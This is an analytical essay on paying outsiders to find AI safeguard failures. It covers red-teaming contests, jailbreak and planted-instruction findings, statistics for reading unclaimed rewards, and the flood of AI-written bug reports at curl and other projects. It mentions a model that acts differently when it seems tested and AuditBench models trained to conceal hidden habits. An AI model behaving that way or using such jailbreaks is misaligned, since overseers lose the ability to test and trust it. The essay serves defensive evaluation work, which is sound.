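On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run, and offered prizes for new ways to make it fail. The prizes totaled $500,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five findings, each with reproducible experiments and a written account of the method. More than 600 teams competed, and the judges named ten top submissions, according to Holistic AI, which produced one of them. If those ten split the prize money equally, each would receive $50,000, several times what anyone won in Gray Swan's spring contest.

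The limit of five findings made it pointless to submit hundreds of variants. The jury could also recognise kinds of failure that nobody had listed beforehand. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the entrant ndurner describes receiving an honourable mention for work on a model that performs differently when it appears to be under test. A contest that counts breaks in fixed scenarios would not have recognised that finding.

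Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that OpenAI asked for "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning ones nobody had identified before. But a well-known jailbreak that still works can refute a safety claim just as well as a new one. If an update weakens a safeguard so that old attacks succeed again, a prize for novelty gives nobody a reason to report the problem.

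An open-weight model suits a contest because everyone can test the same files, and judges can repeat the experiments months later. Repairs are harder because OpenAI can publish a better version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Contests about bias

Some contests test claims that a system treats people fairly. Such claims can be false even when nobody is attacking the system. Twitter held an early contest of this kind in the summer of 2021 for the algorithm that cropped users' photographs. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter had already begun to withdraw automatic cropping after its own study, so the contest added detail about a known problem more than it prompted the fix. Chowdhury led the Twitter team that ran the contest, and Humane Intelligence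 has since run its own bias bounties.

Because a single output rarely proves bias, the finder has to change one characteristic of a person, keep everything else the same, and show that the system's answer changes. In one DEF CON challenge, contestants had to compare a model's answers about a majority and a minority group in this way, and the judges accepted 40% of entries.

Judges may still disagree about what counts. When a contestant got a model to say that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions, some judges saw only a comment on the social value of medicine. Chowdhury thought the model was ranking people, because "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly". An operator that wants to pay for such findings would have to settle these cases in its rules.

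Public contests can bring in people whom a company might not think to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes two that Humane Intelligence helped run: an American exercise in 2024 that was open to all residents and covered three models, and a Singaporean one on cultural bias in nine countries and languages. At Singapore's second contest, contestants took just over an hour and 58 techniques to get past one safeguard in English, but in Khmer the first technique worked at once, according to IMDA (2026), the government agency behind the event. An operator that tests mainly in English could easily miss such a gap, and its claim to have protected the model would be false for Khmer speakers.

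### Many successes, few ideas

Many successes may come from a few ideas. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks from one person, which together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This is valuable because it suggests that different companies' models share a weakness. But a company learns most of this from the first few examples, and the rest mainly help that person climb the ranking.

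Research on automated attack tools suggests that collecting many similar attacks can also lead to weaker defences. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which one tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers trained copies of a small model to resist each collection, then tested them with attacks that weren't in their training. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the model trained on the smaller one failed in 11. The test was small and used tasks the researchers already knew to be vulnerable, but the larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of four setups.

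According to *PIPETTE* (2026), this is probably because the more successful tool applied the same few strategies to more tasks. The researchers built a system that sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for using a new one. A contest could similarly pay in full for the first success with each technique and very little for repeats, though its judges would have as much trouble as a bounty program's in deciding which attacks are really the same.

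The number of entrants can be misleading in the same way. In late 2025, a small group of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract newcomers. By the economists' argument, this will help most if the newcomers use their own approaches instead of copying the leaders.

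### The contest version and the product

Contest results apply to the version the organiser sets up, which may lack some of the product's safeguards. In late 2025, the organisers asked companies to switch off the separate filters that some place around their models. This made the models easier to compare, but an attack that worked in the contest might have failed against the product. A contest can also miss a mistake in the product's own setup if the contest copy is configured correctly.

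Gray Swan's latest contest used targets closer to real products. It opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and added new scenarios weekly until 2 November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, describes the targets as "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in products people use. Fredrikson told Kahn that all models on the public platform have guardrails. The scenarios still ran in simulated environments because a successful attack on a real agent could harm somebody. It is too early to know what the sponsors fixed as a result.

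One success is also weak evidence that an attack is reliable. In late 2025, the organisers evaluated each attack only once per model for practical reasons. When they reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

Even an accurate result goes out of date when the operator changes the model or a filter. Gray Swan has reduced this problem by repeating its competition on planted instructions, which ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026 with new scenarios and the latest models. The new scenarios matter because a company that has received the old attacks can train its model to resist those particular ones.

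## What an unclaimed reward shows

When nobody claims a reward, the operator may cite that as evidence that its safeguard works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists bug bounties among the ways the company assesses its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and rates the remaining risk from known weapons of this kind as "very low but not negligible". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. The model had come out three weeks earlier, but the public had been able to attack it for only about three days before the company suspended access. The statement still had some basis, because expert testers were also working on the model.

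A prize can go unclaimed even when the system is very weak. The cryptographer Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, gives the example of FEAL, a 1980s cipher whose designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize for decoding it. Cryptographers later broke the cipher in several ways, but nobody won the prize.

### What silence does to the odds

Let *p* be the chance, before anyone searches, that the safeguard has a flaw the reward covers. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that somebody would find such a flaw, report it and get the report accepted. If nobody claims the reward, Bayes' rule gives:

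> chance that the flaw exists anyway = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p* is 50%. If searchers would find an existing flaw only 20% of the time, an unclaimed reward lowers the chance that the flaw exists slightly, to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.50), or 44%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%.

The result also depends on the starting figure. For jailbreaks in general, 50% favors the operator, since contestants broke all 22 models in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. With a starting figure of 90%, an unclaimed reward still leaves a 47% chance that the flaw exists, even if the detection rate is 90%.

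Additional searchers raise the detection rate only if they try different things. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 89%. If they all try the same ideas, the chance stays at 20%. Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours add up to 1,000 hours of analysis, and the question is harder to answer now that many finders run the same AI tools.

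The detection rate also depends on what counts as a break, and an operator that decides this also decides whether its own record is clean. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic classed the Amazon researchers' bypass as minor because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. That may well be the right classification.

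### Planting known faults

An operator that simply assumes a high detection rate can make any silence look reassuring. *Error seeding* measures the rate instead. Somebody plants *S* faults without telling the finders, and counts the number *s* that they report. The detection rate is roughly *s* ÷ *S*. If the finders also report *n* real faults, then:

> estimated number of real faults = n × S ÷ s

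Suppose finders report 12 of 20 planted faults, a detection rate of 60%. If they also report nine real faults, the estimated total is 9 × 20 ÷ 12 = 15, so about six remain. If they report no real faults, Bayes' rule with the 60% detection rate lowers a starting 50% chance that a real fault exists to 29%. With only 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the updated chance could be anywhere between 16% and 39%.

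An operator could plant faults in a test copy of a biology filter, with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, since weakening the live filter would be reckless. For example, the test copy could block questions about an invented chemical but have a gap in one language. The operator should pay for planted faults as if they were real, or finders will feel cheated and leave.

The method assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* that this assumption can be unreliable. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and taught each version not to admit its habit. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 36% of runs using ordinary chat and 58% with the best additional tool.

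Success rates varied widely around the average. With that tool, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models, which had learned their habits from written descriptions. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and been trained more strictly to conceal their habits. Ordinary chat exposed a habit concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When the agent also had transcripts from an automated testing tool, it exposed the animal-welfare habit in 37 runs and the deference habit in 41. An operator that planted only faults like the animal-welfare habit would wrongly conclude that its finders catch 94% of all faults.

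### Estimating the unseen from overlap

If two groups search separately, an operator can estimate the number of faults without planting any. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, give the simplest formula for this *capture-recapture* method:

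> estimated number of faults = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose team A finds 12 faults, team B finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Team B found half of the faults team A found, so it presumably found half of all the faults, which would put the total at 20. Together the teams have found 16 different faults, so about four remain to be found.

The estimate is too low when the teams share tools. Suppose there are 20 faults, and two teams running the same attack program find 12 and 10 of them, with nine in common. The estimate is then 12 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 13. The teams have found 13 different faults, so the search looks complete, but seven faults remain. Faults that are easy for everyone to find cause the same error. Teams with different specialities find too few of the same faults, which makes the estimate too high.

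Briand and colleagues tried several versions of the method on real inspections of software requirements. The estimates were generally too low, and were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

The set of faults must also stay the same while people search. In a normal bounty, the operator repairs a fault after the first report, so the next finder can't rediscover it. Finders also have little reason to report duplicates that earn nothing. An operator that wants a usable estimate must give several groups the same frozen version and pay something for duplicates. Even then, the formula is useless if nobody finds anything, because it divides zero by zero. The operator could apply it to lesser faults, but their number may be a poor guide to the number of universal jailbreaks.

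A single pool of reports contains some of the same information. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the chance that the next report describes a new fault from the share of reports that describe a fault nobody else reported. If 10 of 200 reports do, the chance is about 5%.

This figure, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true figure 28%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of runs. The operator must also keep duplicate reports, because without them every fault appears once and the estimate is always 100%. Li and colleagues' running limit takes far more data. For a coding agent, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to get it below 10%.

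### Logging the hours

Bounty announcements usually name a reward and sometimes a winner, but rarely how long the unsuccessful people tried. This is one reason why OpenAI's few safety payouts are so hard to interpret. If finding a flaw takes *T* hours on average, and finders together spend *H* hours, then:

> detection rate = 1 − e^(−H ÷ T)

If planted faults took an average of 500 hours to find, 100 hours of searching would have an 18% chance of finding a given fault, and 1,000 hours an 86% chance. These figures assume that every hour is equally likely to succeed, which is false if finders repeat one another's attempts or run out of ideas.

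Hours without success also give a rough lower limit on *T*. If *T* were less than a third of the hours spent, the chance of no success would be below 5%. Testers spent 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype filter without success, which suggests that people like them would need at least 1,000 hours on average to succeed.

Other people might need far fewer hours to find a failure. OpenAI's testers spent about 230 hours on GPT-5.3-Codex for each jailbreak that passed all six test requests, while the UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The tests differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A useful log would record who searched, which methods they used and how long they spent.

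### Measuring strength by price

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security in money. His measure, the *cost to break*, is the lowest expected cost at which anyone can discover and exploit a vulnerability. If a tester sells a working attack for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the attack at that price. If a company pays $5,000 for every flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop, it can claim that the cost to break is at least $5,000. A reward that rises over time keeps the company from overpaying.

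*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives a hypothetical example. A company resets its reward to $250 when it releases a product. The reward grows by $1 an hour and restarts after each report. (The text gives the rate as $1 a day, but the calculations use hours.) After 32 days without a report, the reward reaches $1,018, and the company advertises this. A rival boasts that nobody has found any flaws in its product, so the company offers $100 for a flaw in the rival's product and soon receives one.

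The posted reward overstates the lower limit because it is more than a finder can expect to earn. If a successful finder has a one-in-three chance of being first and having the finding accepted, an unclaimed $50,000 reward suggests a cost to break above roughly $16,700. The evidence is weaker still if skilled people never heard of the offer or had better-paid work. At the $125 an hour that Schneier assumed for a cryptographer in 1998, a $10,000 prize would pay for two weeks of work.

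Ozment also sees practical problems. A company has to keep paying for as long as it advertises the guarantee, and a burst of reports often follows a release, when customers use the product in ways that testers didn't. Customers may take the resulting repairs as a sign of poor quality. Testers may agree among themselves to wait for a higher price. They may also report a flaw and then sell it to criminals before the company fixes it.

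Schechter also discusses an objection by Eric Rescorla, who doubted that finding vulnerabilities makes software safer. If flaws are so numerous and scattered that two people rarely find the same one, repairing a single flaw does little to protect potential victims. Finders can also wait for the price to rise, since someone else is unlikely to report the same flaw first. That description may fit jailbreaks, which have many variants, better than ordinary software bugs. Schechter's lower limit holds only once the company has repaired every known flaw, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

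Money is also a poor measure of some attackers' motives. A thief may prefer a $50,000 reward to a risky crime that brings in less, but a group that wants a biological weapon isn't making that comparison. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a later summary of work that included Schechter's, treats the strength of software as only one part of the risk, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries.

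The upper limit is much more reliable than the lower one, because a paid claim proves that someone was willing to supply a working attack at that price. But outsiders only learn this limit if the operator discloses the sale. They can't derive either limit from the doubled reward in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), because they don't know whether anyone won the original reward.

### How long a weakened safeguard goes unreported

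This evidence applies only to the version that people attacked. If a failure rate can change arbitrarily between one test and the next, as Li and colleagues note, past results carry no information about the future. If the operator installs a new filter in June, a prize that nobody won in May is therefore no evidence of how well it works.

With a standing bounty, finders keep getting new chances to notice a change. If they have the same chance *q* of reporting a weakened safeguard each week, then:

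> expected delay = 1 ÷ q weeks

If a weakness has a 5% chance of being found each week, the expected delay is 20 weeks. Half of all weaknesses would be found within about 14 weeks, but one in ten would take longer than about 45.

When a system keeps changing, even an endless run of weeks without a report gives only limited assurance. Suppose that each week there is a 0.5% chance that a change weakens the safeguard, and a 5% chance that somebody reports an existing weakness. As weeks pass without a report, the chance that the safeguard is currently weak settles at about 10%, roughly 0.5 divided by 5, because the risk from each week's changes then cancels the reassurance from another week without a report. To lower that figure to 1%, the operator would need to make reports of existing weaknesses about ten times as likely, or harmful changes a tenth as likely.

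Reopening the reward at each release, with fresh publicity or a temporary bonus, brings people back when a new weakness is most likely. If this raises the weekly chance of a report from 5% to 25% for four weeks, the expected delay before a weakness introduced by the release is reported falls from 20 weeks to nine. The chance of a report within those four weeks rises from 19% to 68%.

The benefit is smaller if the relaunch only shifts attention from other times. With a release every 26 weeks and the same total searching, the weekly chance of a report outside the four busy weeks would fall to about 0.8%. If an engineer disconnected the filter in week five, the chance of a report before the next release would be 17%, compared with 68% under steady searching. An operator that often changes its filters between releases also needs finders searching during that time.

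Operators can measure the delay by planting faults in the test copy from time to time and recording how long each one lasts. If four planted faults took 6, 11, 19 and 24 weeks, the average would be 15 weeks. With only four faults, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 55 weeks, so getting a precise figure would take years of planting.

Rerunning old attacks is much quicker. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bounty programme 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew on Claude Fable 5, and 11 worked on the first day. The figures were 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so the newer model was much harder to break with known methods. Eleven is a minimum, because the testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access. An operator that reran known jailbreaks every night could find out by morning that a filter had been disconnected.

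## False, trivial and duplicate reports

A popular reward can overwhelm an operator with bad reports, and someone has to read every report to find the good ones. A false report describes a fault that doesn't exist, a trivial one describes real but harmless behaviour, and a duplicate describes a fault the operator already knows about.

The problem is older than AI-written reports. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a post last edited in 2015, put the share of valid reports at 4.6% for Facebook and 19% on average for the programmes HackerOne hosted. AI has mainly made it easier to write a report that looks convincing.

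### When a doubtful report is worth filing

Suppose a finder has spotted a possible fault and hasn't checked whether it is real. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, *R* the reward and *c* the cost of writing and filing the report, then filing pays on average when:

> p > c ÷ R

If submitting a report costs a finder $5 and a valid report earns $500, the finder profits on average from submitting any report with more than a 1% chance of being right. If only one report in 100 describes a real fault, and the operator spends half an hour checking each one at $100 an hour, checking all 100 costs $5,000, ten times the reward.

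A deposit changes this. The finder pays *D* with each report, gets it back if the operator accepts the report, and loses it otherwise. The average gain from filing is then p × R − (1 − p) × D − c, which is positive when:

> p > (c + D) ÷ (R + D)

A $50 deposit raises the threshold in the example to 10% ($55 ÷ $550). If only one of ten reports identifies a real fault, checking all ten costs $500, and the nine lost deposits would cover $450 of that.

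The work of writing a report used to deter weak submissions much as a deposit does. If a convincing report took an hour that was worth $50 to the finder, filing it for a $500 reward was worthwhile only if the chance of being paid was above 10%, even with no deposit. A tool that cuts the cost to $5 lowers that threshold to 1%.

A deposit is a weaker deterrent when the reward is large. If the reward is $10,000, a $50 deposit sets the threshold at about 0.5%, and the operator would have to require a deposit of roughly $1,100 to raise it back to 10%.

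The same incentive led DEF CON contestants to mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and it can also lead people to file lawsuits in bulk or make frivolous claims for whistleblower awards.

### What happened to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, built into phones, cars and televisions. In *The pressure*, its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. The project began paying for vulnerabilities through HackerOne in April 2019. By the time it stopped, it had confirmed 87 of them, and finders had received more than $100,000. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg thinks the top figure is why every report came labelled critical, as Brockmeier reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026).

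For the first few years, bad reports were a minor nuisance. Of the first 415 reports, 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs, and Stenberg could usually dismiss the bad ones quickly. In 2025, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, which had been above 15%, fell below 5%. Bad reports also took longer to disprove. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included the output of a debugging session. The function it named didn't exist in curl, and the session was fabricated.

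Stenberg tried milder measures before ending payments. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and people admitted it in three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. The project ended payments on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting channel to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

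By April, junk reports were no longer a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported about twice the volume of 2025 and a confirmed rate of 15–16%, three times the earlier rate, which means at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to repair. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, but most were now good.

The good reports also exhausted the team. By about June, more than one report was arriving each day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working hours on them. curl then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, though customers with paid support contracts kept their usual service.

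Next, on 26 October, curl began asking people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and repair them. Stenberg explains the change in *Scrutinize our assessments*. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg accepts that criminals will have slightly more time to look at flaws before they are repaired.

Refusing reports can also delay news of serious flaws. On 15 September Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, found with an AI scanner. If Tong had found it on 1 July, the project would not have heard about it for a month.

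#### Lost payment or better tools

curl stopped paying just as AI tools for finding bugs were improving, so its record can't cleanly separate the two effects.

Stenberg suspected that money attracted the invented reports, and they did dry up within weeks of the last payments. But curl had also moved to a different reporting channel, and on 4 February, a few days into the new arrangement, Stenberg still thought that ending the bounty might make little difference. Payment alone was apparently not enough to cause a flood. According to HackerOne's figures for the previous four quarters, report volume rose sharply at curl but stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, although Node.js had a surge of its own around the turn of the year. Payment was apparently not necessary for a flood either, since one person at Stenberg's talk reported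 a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty.

Better tools are a more plausible explanation for the April figures than curl's decision to end payments. In an informal poll, developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which curl's decision can't have caused in their projects. Ending the payments may well have put off people who had nothing real to report, but it didn't reduce the workload for long.

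An AI company would be taking a risk if it concluded that it can get good reports without paying for them. Someone who finds a flaw in curl gets public credit in CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but a finder bound to secrecy gets no such credit.

### True reports that nobody has time to fix

The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had financed curl's rewards for years, paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, repaired and published. This rule excluded invented reports, but the fund still stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, explained that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between new findings and the capacity to repair them.

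The Internet Bug Bounty fund gave 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project, so a $1,000 award left $200 for the volunteers who did the repair. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, depended on this money. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, as it announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

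Google gave a different reason for freezing part of its own open-source bounty. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google still takes reports about its software supply chain and plans an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

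Google gave no percentage for the "vast majority," which could cover a wide range. In April, about 85% of curl's reports were not confirmed vulnerabilities either, yet Stenberg considered most of them high quality. Without a figure, it is hard to tell whether the queue Google closed had almost no useful reports or just took too much work to review.

Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, blamed amateurs trying out AI, experienced researchers misled by their AI agents, and developers who had automated everything from scan to submission. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of the same problem.

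HackerOne reports that submissions on its platform rose 76% while unresolved critical flaws grew 25-fold. The company sells tools for handling such backlogs, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing them, but the trend fits curl's experience.

Stricter entry rules can keep out false reports, but a backlog of true ones calls for more people to make repairs. Turning true reports away leaves the faults in place, and criminals can find them with the same tools. A backlog of true reports is also evidence against a safety claim, even before anyone repairs the faults. An operator with 300 confirmed jailbreaks awaiting repair already knows that its claim to resist jailbreaks is doubtful, and it should say so.

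#### Trivial, and who decides

Trivial reports can take a lot of work to reject. One finder told curl about a bug that arises only if a web address contains a host name starting with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. curl fixed the bug but refused to list it as a vulnerability. The finder appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, which asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing with curl. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says AI models now produce many reports like this, about combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

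An operator can also call a failure trivial to avoid dealing with it. GitHub, the site where programmers share code, holds users responsible for instructions that an attacker has planted in material they chose to give an AI tool. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for reports of a similar attack if it makes somebody else's agent leak private data. A rule against trivial reports can therefore exclude a class of failures that another company would pay to learn about.

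### Why finders don't check their findings

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models a finder who divides time between searching for faults and checking the ones found. The operator pays for valid reports and does not penalize invalid ones, so the finder does best by not checking at all, since checking takes time from searching without raising the reward for a valid report.

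They compare three ways to change this: a minimum accuracy for finders, a limit on the number of reports, and a deduction from a finder's rewards for each invalid report. In their numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 units to the operator, processing any report costs 1 unit, and a fifth of unchecked discoveries are real.

| Policy | Gain to the operator if all finders check well | Gain if some check badly |
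|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best in a mixed group of finders because each can do as much checking as is worthwhile for them, whereas under a threshold everyone must meet the same standard of accuracy. The limit on reports must be set the most carefully of the three, because a badly chosen limit can leave the operator worse off than no policy. Any of these policies may drive finders away if rewards are low. The numbers are illustrative, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

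A deduction only deters people who have rewards to lose, so it won't stop someone from opening a new account, filing one invented report and leaving. This is probably a bigger problem now than it was in 2016.

### Reputation thresholds

HackerOne gives each user a score called Signal, the average number of reputation points per report. A report that leads to a repair earns 7 points, one that is only informative earns 0, an inapplicable one loses 5 and spam loses 10. Node.js' *Security Reporting* sets a minimum Signal of 1.0.

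Under this scoring, the label a reviewer gives a bad report can matter a great deal to the finder. A finder needs half of their reports to be real if reviewers label all the bad ones inapplicable, but only one in seven if reviewers label them informative.

Thresholds can remove many invalid reports if a few people submit most of them. When HackerOne announced its thresholds in 2016, in *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, it classed 28% of reports as invalid and traced half of those to 10% of its users. Laszka and colleagues credit thresholds and report limits with lowering the invalid share from 54% to about 25%. But the share was already 28% when HackerOne announced the thresholds, so earlier measures must have caused most of the drop.

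Evidence from the AI era is less encouraging. Stenberg found HackerOne's reputation system and settings insufficient for curl, and one convincing false report in 2023 came from a user with a decent reputation. Node.js adopted its threshold after receiving more than 30 reports between December and January, compared with its usual six or seven a month, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. The increase explains why Node.js adopted the threshold, but doesn't show whether it helped.

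Reputation thresholds make reporting harder for newcomers. Node.js asks them to contact its security team in a chat channel before they file anything. Other programmes allow a few trial reports, but a newcomer has to share these across every programme whose threshold they miss, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*. Losing newcomers could be serious for AI safeguards, because the right person to test a filter may be a virologist or a Khmer speaker who has probably never reported a software bug.

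A finder's reputation may also sway reviewers. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The finder with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs, and the finder with the lower reputation got it in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal reputations. This is suggestive at best, because the two reports in a pair could go to companies with different rules, and experienced finders may attach better evidence that a comparison of texts doesn't pick up.

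### Deposits and fees

Schechter proposed long ago that testers should pay the cost of processing their reports. In 2016 Laszka and colleagues wrote that nobody did this, because it would keep too many finders away. Several security platforms for cryptocurrency projects now do:

- Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of 25 USDC (a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit) and returns it for valid reports.
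- Sherlock asks for $250 and uses the money to pay for triage.
- Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* lets each programme decide, and gives $10 as an example.
- The Ethereum Foundation requires a small payment that finders never get back.

With a $500 reward and the same $5 filing cost, a $250 deposit would raise the threshold to 34%, and a $10 deposit would raise it to only about 3%.

The Ethereum Foundation has the payment destroyed, so, unlike an operator that keeps lost deposits, it doesn't profit from rejecting a report.

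There is little evidence of how well deposits work. Sherlock says its deposit filters out poor reports, but it says so in a sales pitch. The programmer Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, thinks even $100 would make a huge difference, and would refund anyone who made an honest mistake. Refunds are easier on beginners, but somebody has to judge who was honest, and Cohen concedes that a plain fee may be necessary if those judgments cause too many arguments.

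Stenberg decided against charging people to submit reports because international payments and refunds would create extra work for curl, and a fee would stop some people from reporting real findings. Cryptocurrency platforms avoid part of the payment work because their users already have digital wallets.

Deposits exclude people without spare money and deter people who don't trust the adjudicator. Suppose a finder is certain that a fault is real but expects the operator to accept only one in four such reports. With a $250 deposit and a $500 reward, filing would lose money on average. Since the rules for AI safeguards are often vague, a deposit could easily deter people from filing valid reports.

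### Proof that a machine can check

An operator can also refuse to read a report until software has confirmed the fault. The Ethereum Foundation wants most finders to show the whole attack working on a small test network that anyone can start, or in an equivalent reproducible test. It discards reports without this proof. Since May 2026, GitHub has required a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and it closes reports that only describe what might happen.

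curl offers some evidence that machine checks keep junk away from people. Proposed changes to its code have to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone spends time on them, and Stenberg says AI-written junk has not been a problem there. The comparison with vulnerability reports isn't clean, because code changes never earned a bounty.

The operator has to check each report on its own system, because finders can submit made-up output, as the invented HTTP/3 report shows. For a jailbreak, the finder could supply the exact prompts, and the operator could run them 20 times on the version named in the safety claim. A program can easily confirm that an agent sent a planted password to a stranger, but an expert still has to judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous.

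Requiring reporters to reproduce a failure excludes anyone who saw one but can't make it happen again, such as a user whose chatbot gave dangerous advice late in a long conversation. It also excludes reports about what people do, for example that nobody reads the alerts. An operator needs some unpaid channel for both kinds of report.

### Paying invited finders more

GitHub (2026) split its bounty programme in two on 27 July. Anyone can still submit reports to the public programme, but the better rewards are for invited finders.

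| Severity | Public reward | Invited reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub has cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level and moved its top rewards to an invited group, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Previously, anyone could earn $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical finding. A person now qualifies for the invited group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. Newcomers below the Signal threshold get up to four trial reports.

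Lowering rewards does little on its own to reduce junk reports. If an unchecked report costs $5 to file, cutting the top reward from $20,000 to $10,000 raises the chance of success needed to break even from 0.025% to 0.05%, which will deter almost nobody. But a careful finder who spends weeks searching loses half of their expected income. The limit on trial reports probably reduces junk more.

People who come across one serious fault and never look for another lose the most. Google's results after it raised its rewards give some support to GitHub's decision to favor regular reporters. GitHub's invited group is at least open to anyone who produces the findings. The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic select people before they have found anything, so an unknown finder can't earn a place by bypassing the filter first.

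### Automated triage

AI can also screen the reports. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort published HackerOne reports into valid and invalid. It identified only 28% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejected 9% of the valid ones.

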